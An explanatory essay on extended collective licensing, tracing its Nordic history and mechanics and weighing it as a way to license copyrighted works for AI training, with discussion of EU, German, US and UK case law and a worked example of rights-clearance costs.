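# Extended collective licensing as a way to pay for AI training data

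## How extended collective licensing began and how it works

Extended collective licensing is a way to license copyright works in bulk. An organisation that represents many authors in a field, such as composers, negotiates a licence with a user. A statute then extends the licence to similar works by authors who never joined the organisation. Those authors have a right to payment and can usually withdraw their works. The Nordic countries wrote the first such statutes at the start of the 1960s, for broadcasting, and later used the same approach for school photocopying, office copying, library collections and old television programmes.

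Lawyers now discuss extended collective licensing for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train their models on enormous numbers of texts, pictures and recordings, many of them under copyright. Axhamn (2025) proposes it as a fair way to obtain the permissions that training may require, in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*. How well it suits AI training depends a good deal on the purpose for which Nordic legislators designed it.

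### Millions of works, unknown owners

Copyright consists mainly of exclusive rights, which are rights to do things that only the author may do or allow others to do. The Swedish copyright bill of 1960, which the parliamentary law committee Första lagutskottet (1960) reviewed, gave the author the exclusive right to make copies of the work and to make it available to the public, whether in its original form or altered, translated or adapted.

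A publisher who wants to translate one novel can write to the author and agree on a fee without much trouble. But a radio station plays a vast number of songs and often cannot know in advance which ones it will need. The transaction costs of finding each composer, negotiating, tracking use and sending the money can exceed what the permission is worth.

Collective management organisations exist to reduce such costs. Authors give an organisation a mandate to license their works, collect the fees and pay them out. A Swedish broadcaster could sign one contract with STIM, the Swedish performing rights society, for the right to use the works of all the composers STIM represented.

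The contract did not cover non-members, the rightsholders who had given the organisation no mandate. Most non-members are foreigners, according to *Cross-border extended collective licensing* (Axhamn and Guibault, 2011), and they also include the heirs of dead authors. Music organisations in different countries now represent one another's members fairly widely, but they did not in the late 1950s. A voluntary collective licence, which covers only rightsholders who have agreed to it, therefore left some songs out, and users could not easily tell which ones because a song does not show which organisations its composer belongs to.

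### The broadcasters' problem

Nordic broadcasters had contracts with the national organisations, but they dealt with the gap by no longer checking whether a given piece of music fell under them. The organisations knew this and tolerated it. They even guaranteed to cover the claim if a non-member demanded damages from a broadcaster.

A guarantee of that kind shifts financial risk from one party to another but does not change the criminal law, so broadcasting a non-member's song without permission was still an offence. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophavsretten til litterære og kunstneriske værker* (1960), the copyright bill before the Danish parliament, set the penalty for infringement at a fine or up to three months' detention. Axhamn and Guibault cite an argument from the legal literature that a private firm might risk infringement in the hope that nobody would notice, while a public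 institution cannot reasonably plan to break the law.

The broadcasters first asked for a compulsory licence, a form of statutory licence in which the law grants permission in return for payment and the author cannot refuse. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, already allowed such licences for broadcasting. The rightsholders' organisations bluntly rejected the idea, and so did the committee drafting the Swedish legislation. They thought it restricted authors' exclusive rights too much and favoured broadcasters unfairly over other users. They also thought broadcasters had the staff to find non-members and negotiate with them, alone or with the organisations' help.

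The broadcasters then proposed the extended licence, and this time the rightsholders and the legislators agreed. Their agreement is a little surprising, because some of the old objections still applied. The new proposal also gave broadcasters a privilege that no other user had and relieved them of the search for non-members. But the extended licence had to be negotiated. A statutory licence binds authors whether or not any of them has accepted the terms, whereas an extended licence takes effect only after an organisation representing many authors has signed it, and a non-member who dislikes the terms can forbid the use.

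Legislators justified the privilege by citing the scale of broadcasting, the size of its audience and its value for education and culture. They also pointed to the "semi-official" character of the Nordic broadcasters, each of which was then the only broadcaster in its country. They expected a public monopoly to abuse the provision less than an ordinary company would.

Extended collective licensing is modelled on Nordic labour law, under which the terms of a collective agreement between unions and employers can apply to workers outside the union. Svante Bergström, the Swedish professor who coined the term "extended collective licence", applied the same idea to authors. By then Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had long been working on common copyright rules. Första lagutskottet (1970) dated the start to 1938, when the four governments agreed to study joint legislation. The Swedish experts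 delivered their draft in 1956, and the Swedish parliament adopted a revised version in 1960.

The first provision, § 22 of the Swedish bill, applied to a broadcaster chosen by the government. If an organisation representing a large number of Swedish authors in the field had agreed to let it broadcast literary and musical works, the broadcaster could also use published works of the same kind by authors outside the organisation. Those authors then had a right to payment. The provision excluded works for the stage because collective agreements for plays were rare and producers could deal with the playwright directly.

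It also left out any work whose author had forbidden the broadcast or would probably object to it. The Swedish legislators meant the last exclusion for cases such as an author who had changed political, religious or artistic views since writing the work. The Danish bill had the same structure, except that broadcasters had to respect an author's express ban but did not have to guess at unspoken objections, and disputes over the amount of payment went to a special tribunal.

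This mostly legalised what the broadcasters and the organisations were already doing. Axhamn and Guibault accept that the main purpose was to protect users. Extended collective licensing now has a reputation for protecting authors, but most of those protections came later.

### Photocopiers, and the spread to other fields

The Swedish legislators of 1960 put a free exception, a statutory licence and an extended licence in one statute, each for a different use, rather than treating the extended licence as a general remedy. Under the free exception, teachers could tape published works for temporary classroom use without asking or paying anyone. Första lagutskottet wanted this rule read generously, so that schools would have as much freedom as possible. Under the statutory licence, compilers of schoolbooks and hymnals could reprint short pieces five years after publication, for a fee but without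 the author's consent.

Opinion had changed by 1980, when Sweden legislated on photocopying in schools. A government bill declared that "no responsible person would suggest an exception for free photocopying in educational institutions". Legislators thought that an exception on that scale would harm authors unreasonably and break Sweden's treaty obligations. They also rejected a statutory licence, preferring to build on the collective agreements that schools and organisations already had. They expected that free negotiation would normally bring authors more money than a fee set by law. They stated that the plan depended on a working market, in which both schools and the organisation were willing to sign.

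A broadcaster can record what it chooses to play, but in practice nobody could monitor what thousands of teachers photocopied. Photocopying agreements therefore often provided only for a lump sum, calculated from rough statistics gathered at a few schools. The organisation usually decided internally how to divide the money, so the agreement did not settle what any author would get. Extending the agreement to non-members was therefore no longer enough, and legislators added rules on equal treatment, individual claims and mediation. They also dropped the user's duty to refrain from using a work when its author would probably object.

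Extended collective licensing then spread field by field. In Sweden, for example, office copying went from a free use to a licensed one. In 1960 Första lagutskottet held that private use included making a photocopy for each of several employees of a company who needed the same text. In 2005 Sweden narrowed its private-copying exception to exclude copies for colleagues, and introduced an extended collective licence for agencies and businesses to cover them instead.

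Broadcasters' archives came next. Regeringskansliet's *Återanvändning av upphovsrättsligt skyddat material som finns i radio- och tv-företagens programarkiv* (2008), a Swedish ministry memorandum, recommended an extended licence for reusing old programmes because it is hard to find everyone who holds rights in them. Sweden added a provision for archives and libraries in 2013 and one for uses in press publications in 2022.

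According to Axhamn, Nordic legislators gave much the same reasons each time. They required an evident demand for using works in bulk and a legitimate public interest in making that use legal. Individual contracts and ordinary collective ones had to be unable to meet the demand because clearing non-members' rights cost too much. Legislators also had to regard an exception or a statutory licence as going too far, since authors ought to be paid through free negotiation. They also worried that those alternatives might conflict with international or EU law.

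These reasons combine a measurable claim, that clearing rights one by one costs too much, with a judgement that authors are owed payment based on negotiation. The economic argument for negotiation is weaker than the legislators assumed. Axhamn and Guibault, who are sympathetic to extended collective licensing, call the belief that free negotiation always pays authors better a presumption without support in practice.

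Denmark introduced a general provision in 2008 because writing a new one for each technology had become tiresome. It lets an organisation and a user define the field of use, and the statute extends whatever they agree. The provision applies only where getting consent from the rightsholders, individually or through their organisations, is nearly impossible. The agreement must state expressly that it will have extended effect, and it cannot override a contract an author has already made.

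Sweden followed in 2013. The stated aim of the government bill behind the reform, Regeringen's *Förbättrade möjligheter till licensiering av upphovsrätt* (2013), was to make it easier for users to sign agreements that also cover authors outside the organisation. Norway has a general provision as well. General provisions are probably the most useful part of this history for AI training, because they allow licences for uses that no legislator had thought of.

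### The five parts

Since the photocopying reform, the standard Nordic model has had five parts: the extension itself, equal treatment, individual claims to payment, withdrawal and mediation.

The extension solves the problem that the guarantees could not. Once an organisation and a user have an agreement, the user may use works of the same kind by non-members on the same terms. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Is the Nordic ECL model a possible solution for online dissemination* (2011) stresses that this removes the risk of criminal sanctions as well as civil claims. The statute applies the agreement to non-members' works without making them members. The extension covers only what the parties agree on, even if the statute permits more. Under a provision for a particular field, any terms that go beyond what the statute permits do not bind non-members. If the parties reach no agreement, every author's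 exclusive right remains unchanged.

The parties can also set different prices for different kinds of work, or exclude commercially valuable works. The argument for binding non-members to these terms depends on the organisation's representativeness, the legal test of whether it represents enough rightsholders in the field. Terms that many authors have accepted are probably tolerable for others like them, and most non-members would get worse terms if they negotiated alone.

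An organisation that receives a lump sum and divides it by a private rule could favour its members. The statutes therefore require it to treat non-members like members, both when it pays out money and when it spends it on shared benefits. Nordic organisations spend a fair amount on such benefits, including pensions, stipends and training. The rule also has a diplomatic purpose. The Berne Convention obliges each country to treat foreign authors as well as it treats its own, and a scheme that covered foreigners' works but paid mainly locals would be hard to defend. However, legislators did not think a non-member should share in benefits such as stipends if there was reason to believe that schools had made little or no use of the author's works.

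A non-member who can prove how much a user has copied a work may demand separate payment for it from the organisation, even if the organisation pays equal shares or no individual shares at all. In this respect non-members are better off than members, at least on paper. But the amount of copying is hard to prove, because neither the user nor the organisation has to keep records of individual works. The scheme exists because such records are impractical. Axhamn (2017), in *The Consistency of the Nordic Extended Collective Licencing Model*, concludes that the right is probably more theoretical than practical in most cases.

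The statutory licence failed because of the objection that it would override authors' power to refuse. Extended collective licensing can meet that objection by letting authors withdraw their works. An author who withdraws a work regains the exclusive right to it and can forbid the use or negotiate a separate deal. Accounts of the model usually list withdrawal as a standard feature, but the statutes did not always guarantee it. In 2011 Axhamn and Guibault found that authors could not withdraw under most Nordic provisions. *The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses* (Bergstrøm, 2026) reports that Sweden guaranteed withdrawal nearly everywhere, while Denmark, Finland and Norway guaranteed it only under some provisions and otherwise left the matter to the agreement. Denmark has since added the right because a 2019 EU directive requires it, and Norway has proposed to do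 the same.

Legislators added mediation alongside the photocopying provision to make agreements more likely. Without an agreement there is nothing to extend, so if a school authority and an organisation reach a deadlock, the schools have no lawful way to copy in bulk and authors go unpaid. Mediation takes place between the organisation and the user, so it doesn't help a non-member with a grievance.

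### One payment, from a school to a non-member

Suppose a teacher in Sweden photocopies a chapter by a Canadian writer who has no connection with any Swedish organisation. The copying is legal without the writer's permission because the school is covered by an agreement with the organisation for printed works. Nobody records the copying, and the school's side pays the organisation a lump sum that reflects surveys of copying at a small number of schools, which may not include this one.

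The organisation then pools the money and divides it according to a rule called its distribution key. If it pays authors individually, the Canadian writer should get what a Swedish member would get in her place. If it spends the money on stipends, she is entitled to be considered for them on equal terms, provided there is reason to think that schools use her work to more than a negligible extent.

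In principle, the organisation is responsible for getting the money to non-members. A 2010 Swedish government inquiry found, according to Axhamn and Guibault, that the organisations did try to find and pay them, including those who were foreign. If the organisation cannot find a non-member, it keeps the money and may spend it on collective purposes that benefit its members.

A writer may also find out about the copying herself and think her share of the payment is too small. Because the school has already paid, she has to claim from the organisation, within three years of the year in which the copying took place. She can show how much schools copied her chapter or, if she can't, rely on the organisation's survey figures. In Denmark, a copyright tribunal could settle the dispute. Few writers will sue over a photocopied chapter, but in Sweden and Finland the ordinary courts were the only option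 in 2011 because neither country had a special procedure.

The closest thing to a test of non-members' right to claim payment is in Swedish broadcasting, where they can ask a court to set the amount. Axhamn and Guibault knew of no case in which a court had awarded more than the organisation's own distribution plan would have paid. That might mean that the plans were fair or, equally, that suing was never worth the trouble. Either way, non-members depend far more on the organisation's honesty and competence than on their right to claim.

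### What the earlier schemes relied on

The users in these schemes were usually easy to identify and located in the country. The Danish bill of 1960 named its beneficiaries as Danmarks Radio and the broadcasters of the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Schools, libraries and government agencies are also easy to find, and they have good reason to be seen obeying the law. Location matters because copyright is territorial. As Bergstrøm explains, the extension does not reach acts that take place under another country's law. A Danish licence can cover the use in Denmark of works from all over the world, but it does not permit copies that an AI developer makes on servers abroad.

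The schemes also needed organisations that users trusted to deliver the rights and authors trusted to pass on the money, including money for people who had never heard of the organisation. In Denmark, Norway and Finland, a ministry approves each organisation before it can grant extended licences. Sweden had no such approval when Axhamn and Guibault wrote, and relied mostly on competition law to regulate the organisations. Axhamn and Guibault attribute the Nordic success to the setting more than to the wording of the statutes, and warn other countries against copying the rules alone. Axhamn repeats the warning for machine learning, because a country without established and reliable organisations may have none that could grant extended licences.

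Bergstrøm counts public funds among the conditions for success, together with legislative will and a culture that accepts collective management of rights. In 2014, for example, Finland's National Gallery and the Ministry of Education and Culture signed an extended licence with two organisations representing visual artists and photographers, so that the gallery could put its Finnish art online. A lump sum covered the rights for as long as they last, and an annual payment covers new works in the collection. Norway's National Library has a comparable agreement for its digitised books, at a price that the European Commission once considered excessive. In both cases a public institution bought access for the public and did not need to earn the fee back from customers.

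## When AI training needs a licence

A school pays for a photocopying licence because copying without one would infringe copyright. An AI developer has the same reason to pay only if training its model, or offering the model to users, would infringe copyright without permission. Courts have not settled how much AI training the law allows without permission or payment, and the answer differs from country to country.

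### The copies a developer makes

Training a language model involves several kinds of copying. The developer first collects text, mostly with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads a copy of each. The developer then stores the text and prepares it for the model. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court's judgment in GEMA v OpenAI, describes this preparation. Software converts the material into machine-readable text, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a number, and the resulting string of numbers is still a copy of the original work.

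During training, the software runs these numbers through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the values that determine what it produces. Most of what the model picks up is statistical information, such as which words tend to occur together, and copyright does not protect such information. But a computer must load a text into memory to analyse it, and EU law treats even a fleeting technical copy as a reproduction. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by a group of legal scholars, traces that choice to a 1991 directive on computer programs. Some of the scholars who signed the opinion still disagree with that choice.

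Sometimes a model also learns a passage so closely that it can reproduce the text when a user asks for it, which researchers call memorisation. This is more likely with texts that appear on many websites, such as the lyrics of hit songs. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data and filtering the model's answers, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), even the best techniques do not eliminate it. If memorised text counts as a copy, the developer has a copyright problem for as long as it keeps the model, even after deleting the training data.

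### What EU law allows for free

The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, including for profit, without asking or paying the rightsholder. A separate exception in Article 3 covers scientific research organisations.

The EU adopted these rules before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers have argued over whether they apply to generative AI. The European Copyright Society thinks they do, at least for part of the process. The directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 presupposes that model developers can use the exception. But the exception covers only copying for analysis, not what a developer does with the finished model, such as building it into a product or generating answers for users.

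A rightsholder can take a work out of the exception by reserving their rights, and for online works the reservation should be machine-readable. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. The file covers only the website it is on, and the same work may appear on many others.

The dispute between GEMA, the German music organisation, and OpenAI shows the difficulty of reserving rights. In 2022 GEMA changed its contracts with its members so that it could reserve rights on their behalf. It posted a reservation on its website, and in December 2023 it wrote to OpenAI's parent company to point this out. OpenAI argued that the notice was not machine-readable, and said that the disputed lyrics came from pages whose owners had not used robots.txt to block its crawler. Both accounts of the facts could be true, because a songwriter doesn't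 control the settings of every website that prints her lyrics.

Wolters Kluwer also notes that reservations have no standard format, that crawlers can ignore them, and that courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about which ones are valid. The technical side may be improving. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training. But even a perfect signal would only keep works out of training and would not pay anyone, which is why some scholars would rather replace reservations with a right to payment.

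### Reserving a work, then licensing it

Once a rightsholder has reserved a work, the developer needs permission to mine it, and a collective management organisation can sell that permission through an extended collective licence. Denmark's Ministry of Culture approved the first such licence in December 2025, for AI tools that schools and workplaces use internally (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). Several Danish organisations, including the music society Koda, had already advised their members to reserve their rights, and the public broadcaster DR had reserved its own.

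An author who has reserved a work but does not want the organisation to license it can also withdraw it from the extended licence. Foged calls this a "double opt-out". Developers can mine a work for free if its author has not reserved it. An author who reserves the work and leaves it in the extended licence is entitled to a share of the licence fee.

The table applies to a developer who has lawful access to a work and has bought an extended licence that covers both ordinary training copies and copies outside the exception, such as memorised text.

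| Does the author reserve the work? | Does the author withdraw it from the licence? | Copies within the exception | Copies outside the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Free; the author gets nothing | The developer pays the organisation, and the author gets a share |
| No | Yes | Free; the author gets nothing | The author gets money only from an individual deal |
| Yes | No | The developer pays the organisation, and the author gets a share | The developer pays the organisation, and the author gets a share |
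| Yes | Yes | The author gets money only from an individual deal | The author gets money only from an individual deal |

This arrangement is awkward for authors because those willing to accept a fee for training must first forbid it, and those who want no training at all must object twice, by different methods.

It also makes the extension to non-members less useful for ordinary training copies, especially when authors are hard to reach. A composer who has never heard of the organisation has probably not reserved her works and has authorised nobody to do so for her. Unless her publisher or a website owner has made a valid reservation, a developer can already mine her songs for free under the exception.

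An extended licence adds more for copies that the exception does not cover. In a 2023 proposal, quoted at length in Foged's *Extended collective licensing for text and data mining (AI)* (2024), the Danish Ministry of Culture argued that the exceptions do not give full access to protected works and that extended licences could fill the gaps. The value of a licence therefore depends heavily on how large the gaps are.

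### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the directive means, now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers. Its claim rests on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications. The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers, and the European Copyright Society criticised the Hungarian court for confusing the two subjects.

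An advocate general proposes a solution to the judges before they deliberate. On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He calls them hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also thinks training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right would not apply to it.

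Szpunar still discusses training in case it helps the Court, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. He accepts that training involves reproducing protected works, but concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the same conclusion. He also thinks the exception need not be read more narrowly to satisfy the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

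Developers would still have to meet the exception's two conditions. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks the first bars them from taking works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or getting around technical protection. The second requires them to respect reservations of rights. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to reserve rights and suggests that even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. That would make it easier for website owners to reserve their rights, and each valid reservation makes a licence more useful to a developer.

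Szpunar treats the chatbot's answers separately and more strictly. Gemini can look up current web pages to answer a user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He regards this as an online use of the articles. Publishers have no monopoly on the news itself, so an answer that only reports facts from a lawfully accessed article does not infringe their right. But Google may infringe it if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if the answer borrows so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

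A licence that covers only training would be no defence against such a claim, because the chatbot can copy an article that was not used to train the model. If the judges follow Szpunar, news publishers may have more to sell in live access than in training data.

The Court has not ruled. Its judges began deliberating after the opinion, which does not bind them. Cornelißen reports that they have set no date for the judgment. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor whose work Szpunar cites, says in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that he cautions against drawing overly broad conclusions from his opinion.

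### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court had been stricter with developers a year earlier. On 11 November 2025, it ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German song lyrics. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data but disputed whether they were also in the models.

GEMA's lawyers tested this by asking ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o. The answers, which did not come from a web search, closely resembled the lyrics but often contained errors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judges decided that the songs were too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

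OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and instructing the custom chatbots to act as experts on song lyrics. It also argued that a model contains only parameters, and that nobody can point to the ones that make up a given song. The judges held that a work spread across a model's parameters is still a copy if a user can make it perceptible again.

They then held that the text and data mining exception did not cover that copy. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, they reasoned that the exception allows copying only for analysis, and only if the copying does not interfere with rightsholders' interests in exploiting their works. This covered preparing the training data but not keeping the lyrics in the model. The court also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

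The judgment's effect on training that memorises nothing is less clear. According to an editorial headnote to the published text, the exception does not cover training the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* reads the judgment as confirming that the exception covers training as long as the model does not memorise the works.

The same chamber came closer to Open Future's reading on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company with an AI music generator. As Conventus Law reports, the judges said that the exception applies to generative AI training in principle, but added that it does not apply to training on protected works at all if current technology cannot prevent memorisation. OpenAI had told the court in its own case that it could not completely prevent its models from reproducing training data. If higher courts accept the judges' added remark, the exception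 may be of little use to frontier developers, who would need licences even for works that nobody has reserved.

That remark is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's view that training is generally free. The narrower finding that a model contains a copy of any song it can reproduce is easier to reconcile with his opinion. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the OpenAI judgment for drawing broad conclusions about training from curated examples. This objection is somewhat persuasive against a general rule for all training, but much less so against a finding about nine songs.

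Neither Munich judgment is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending when the music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026) on 31 July. The appeal court could refer the question of memorisation to the Court of Justice.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining, so developers there rely on fair use, a general defence. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training language models on books, in Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta.

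Both rulings have limits. The judge in Bartz did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books, and the judge in Kadrey thought that authors with better evidence of market harm could win. The models in both cases had not reproduced the books for users, which the Munich judges in the Suno case stressed when they distinguished the rulings. Both are also trial court decisions, which do not bind other judges. An American developer that obtains its copies lawfully and keeps them out of its model's answers therefore has a good argument that it needs no licence, though it may still buy one to avoid a lawsuit.

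In the United Kingdom, the copyright exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works there to train a commercial model generally needs permission. But this requirement matters little if the company trains its model elsewhere. In Getty Images v Stability AI, which the High Court in London decided on 4 November 2025, the picture agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court then held that the image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

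A week later, the Munich court reached the opposite result on OpenAI's models, partly because GEMA had shown that the models could reproduce particular songs.

### Models trained abroad

Frontier developers do most of their training outside the Nordic countries, so a Danish or Norwegian extended licence does not cover that training. American law governs the copies that a developer makes in an American data centre. An organisation could sell worldwide permission to use its members' works if those members have authorised it to do so, but that would be a voluntary collective licence, because it would not extend to non-members.

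A Danish extended licence could still cover a Danish company that trains or adapts a model on local servers, or employees who copy articles into an AI tool. If other courts follow the Munich judges, it could also cover the memorised text in an American model stored on a server in Denmark. OpenAI had servers in Germany, and it told the Munich court that an order against copies in its models would force it to stop operating there. A developer in that position might pay a good deal for a local licence. It might instead move its servers abroad, although it could still be liable for answers that reproduce protected works for Danish users.

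Szpunar also considers whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the EU. According to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he compares this to copying a book without permission in one country and distributing the copies in another. TechnoLlama objects that training creates a different product, which does not contain copies as such. That fairly describes most of what a model learns, but the lyrics in the Munich case are a counterexample.

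In the Suno case, the Munich judges went further and ruled directly on the training in the United States. They applied American law and rejected fair use, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download protection and its model reproduced the songs. According to Conventus Law, this route is open only to collective management organisations, at least one infringement must take place in Germany, and an American court might not enforce the judgment. GEMA's right to sue also came from its contracts with authors. A Danish organisation has no such contracts with non-members, so it probably could not sue for them in the same way.

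The AI Act may reach further. It requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting reservations, and its preamble says that this should apply wherever they train. The European Copyright Society considers it unclear how such a duty fits with territorial copyright. If the duty applies worldwide, these developers would have to leave out reserved works or get permission from their owners even when training in the United States. Authors would still have no right to payment under it.

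## The cost of clearing rights, one by one and collectively

Nordic legislators justified extended licences partly by the transaction costs of clearing rights one by one, and the EU has since written that reasoning into law. Article 12 of the 2019 copyright directive lets a country extend a licence to non-members where getting permission from each rightsholder is "typically onerous and impractical" (Smith, 2025, *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*). The cost of clearing rights therefore affects both whether a country may offer an extended licence and whether anyone would want one.

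### Search, negotiation, monitoring and payment

Transaction costs come from search, negotiation, monitoring and payment. Search can be hard even when the author is famous, because it includes finding out who owns the rights. In the keynote talk *Generative AI*, Samuelson (2025), a copyright professor at Berkeley, asks whether permission to train on a book should come from the publisher or the author. Authors often assign rights to their publishers, but nobody signing the older contracts had AI training in mind, so the answer may depend on the wording of each contract.

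Negotiation is also slow, because the two sides have to agree on what material the developer wants and how it will use it. Smith, general counsel of an American trade group for news publishers, observes that AI developers may be reluctant to accept strict limits on use.

The table shows who does each task under three kinds of licence.

| Task | Individual licences | Voluntary collective licence | Extended collective licence |
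|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The developer finds every owner | The developer checks which works the licence covers | The organisation looks for non-members after the use, in order to pay them |
| Negotiation | The developer signs a contract with each owner | One contract covers all members | One contract covers members and non-members |
| Monitoring | Each owner checks on the developer | The organisation checks for its members | The organisation checks for everyone |
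| Payment | The developer pays each owner | The organisation pays its members | The organisation pays its members and tries to pay non-members |

Under an extended licence, a developer can use non-members' works without negotiating with them or finding them first. The organisation takes over monitoring and payment, along with any searching needed to pay people. If its search fails, one author goes unpaid but the developer keeps its permission, whereas a developer that had to search first could not lawfully use the work after a failed search.

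Monitoring ought to be easier for AI training than it was for photocopying, because a developer can keep a record of the files it trains on. It would also need such records in order to exclude withdrawn works from training.

Some costs remain under any kind of licence, because developers need a copy of a work as well as permission to use it. Samuelson points out that collective organisations generally don't have the data that developers need, which is one reason developers make deals with publishers directly. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, gives the example of OpenAI's contracts with the news publishers Axel Springer and News Corp. OpenAI pays them for access to articles behind paywalls, which an extended licence would not provide, and for the right to show summaries in ChatGPT.

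### What libraries found

Libraries ran into these costs when they began to digitise their collections. In December 2009 the European Commission asked them how much time and money they spent on clearing rights. It wrote to 17 representatives of institutions with experience of digitisation, including the British Library and the German national library, and circulated its questions on library associations' mailing lists. It received 22 replies, several with detailed tables. Vuopala (2010) analysed the replies in *Assessment of the Orphan works issue and Costs for Rights Clearance*, and also used earlier government reports and a survey of European film archives.

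Clearing rights was expensive and overwhelmed many of the institutions. They held many orphan works, which are works still under copyright whose owners nobody can identify or locate. The proportion of orphan works was high for almost every kind of work, especially photographs and audiovisual material. Vuopala also found that a work cost more to clear the older it was and the less economic value it had.

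This last finding is the most useful one for AI training. Anyone who clears rights one by one spends the most on the least valuable works, because their owners are often hard to reach. The publisher of a current bestseller has an office that handles permission requests, whereas the rights in a forgotten pamphlet may have passed to grandchildren who don't know they own them.

However, the study does not provide a reliable average cost. Twenty-two institutions chose to reply, and those with bad experiences may have been more eager to do so. Vuopala warned that the figures only illustrate the size of the problem. Even counting orphan works was difficult, because an institution has to search for a work's owner before it can conclude that the work is an orphan.

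A library that wants to put its whole collection online has to clear every item or leave gaps. An AI developer can skip a photograph whose owner it cannot find and train on another one, so a single orphan work is less of a problem. But a developer works with far more material than a library and may have to skip a lot of it.

### Clearing ten million works

Collective organisations commonly cover their costs by keeping a percentage of the money they handle. Publishers' Licensing Services, a British organisation, keeps a little over 5%, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*. The full overhead is probably higher, because a separate body, the Copyright Licensing Agency, develops the AI licence and has its own costs to cover.

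A worked example shows how much difference such an organisation could make. Suppose a developer wants to license ten million works at an average fee of $5 each, or $50 million in total. That fee is an assumption, and so are these costs:

- clearing a single work takes one hour of staff time at $40;
- a contract with a large publisher costs $100,000 in staff and legal time;
- a collective agreement costs $2 million to negotiate.

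The 5% overhead in the example comes from PLS. The number of publishers comes from *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025), which puts the membership of the Association of American Publishers at about 110. The example also assumes that those 110 publishers control all ten million works.

| How the developer clears the works | Calculation | Transaction cost | Cost per work |
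|---|---|---|---|
| One work at a time | 10 million × $40 | $400 million | $40.00 |
| One publisher at a time | 110 × $100,000 | $11 million | $1.10 |
| One collective agreement | $2 million + 5% of $50 million | $4.5 million | $0.45 |

Clearing the works one at a time would cost eight times as much as the licence fees and occupy roughly 6,000 people for a year. Even if the true cost per work were a tenth of the assumed cost, the developer would spend $40 million on clearance to pay out $50 million in licence fees.

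The collective agreement's advantage over the 110 contracts is much smaller, at 65 cents per work, and a publisher may well consider that a small price for choosing its own terms. The cost of clearing rights depends far more on the number of owners than on the number of works.

The 5% overhead is the least certain figure in the example. At that rate, the organisation has 25 cents per work to keep records, find the owner and send the money. PLS handles money for publishers that have joined it, so it has a good idea where to send payments. An organisation that also covers non-members has to look for them. If it spent an hour searching for the owner of one work in a hundred, the searches would cost $4 million and its overhead would rise from 5% to 13%. If it spent an hour on every work, the searches would cost $400 million, to distribute $50 million.

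The organisation can avoid spending more on finding a rightsholder than it would pay them only by giving up the search. An extended licence is cheap partly because the organisation is allowed to do this.

Higher fees would make searching more worthwhile. Google offered authors and publishers $60 per book in a proposed settlement that would have let it sell access to all the books it had scanned unless the copyright owners opted out. A court rejected the settlement, but at $60 per book, an hour of searching would have cost two-thirds of the fee, compared with eight times the lower fee.

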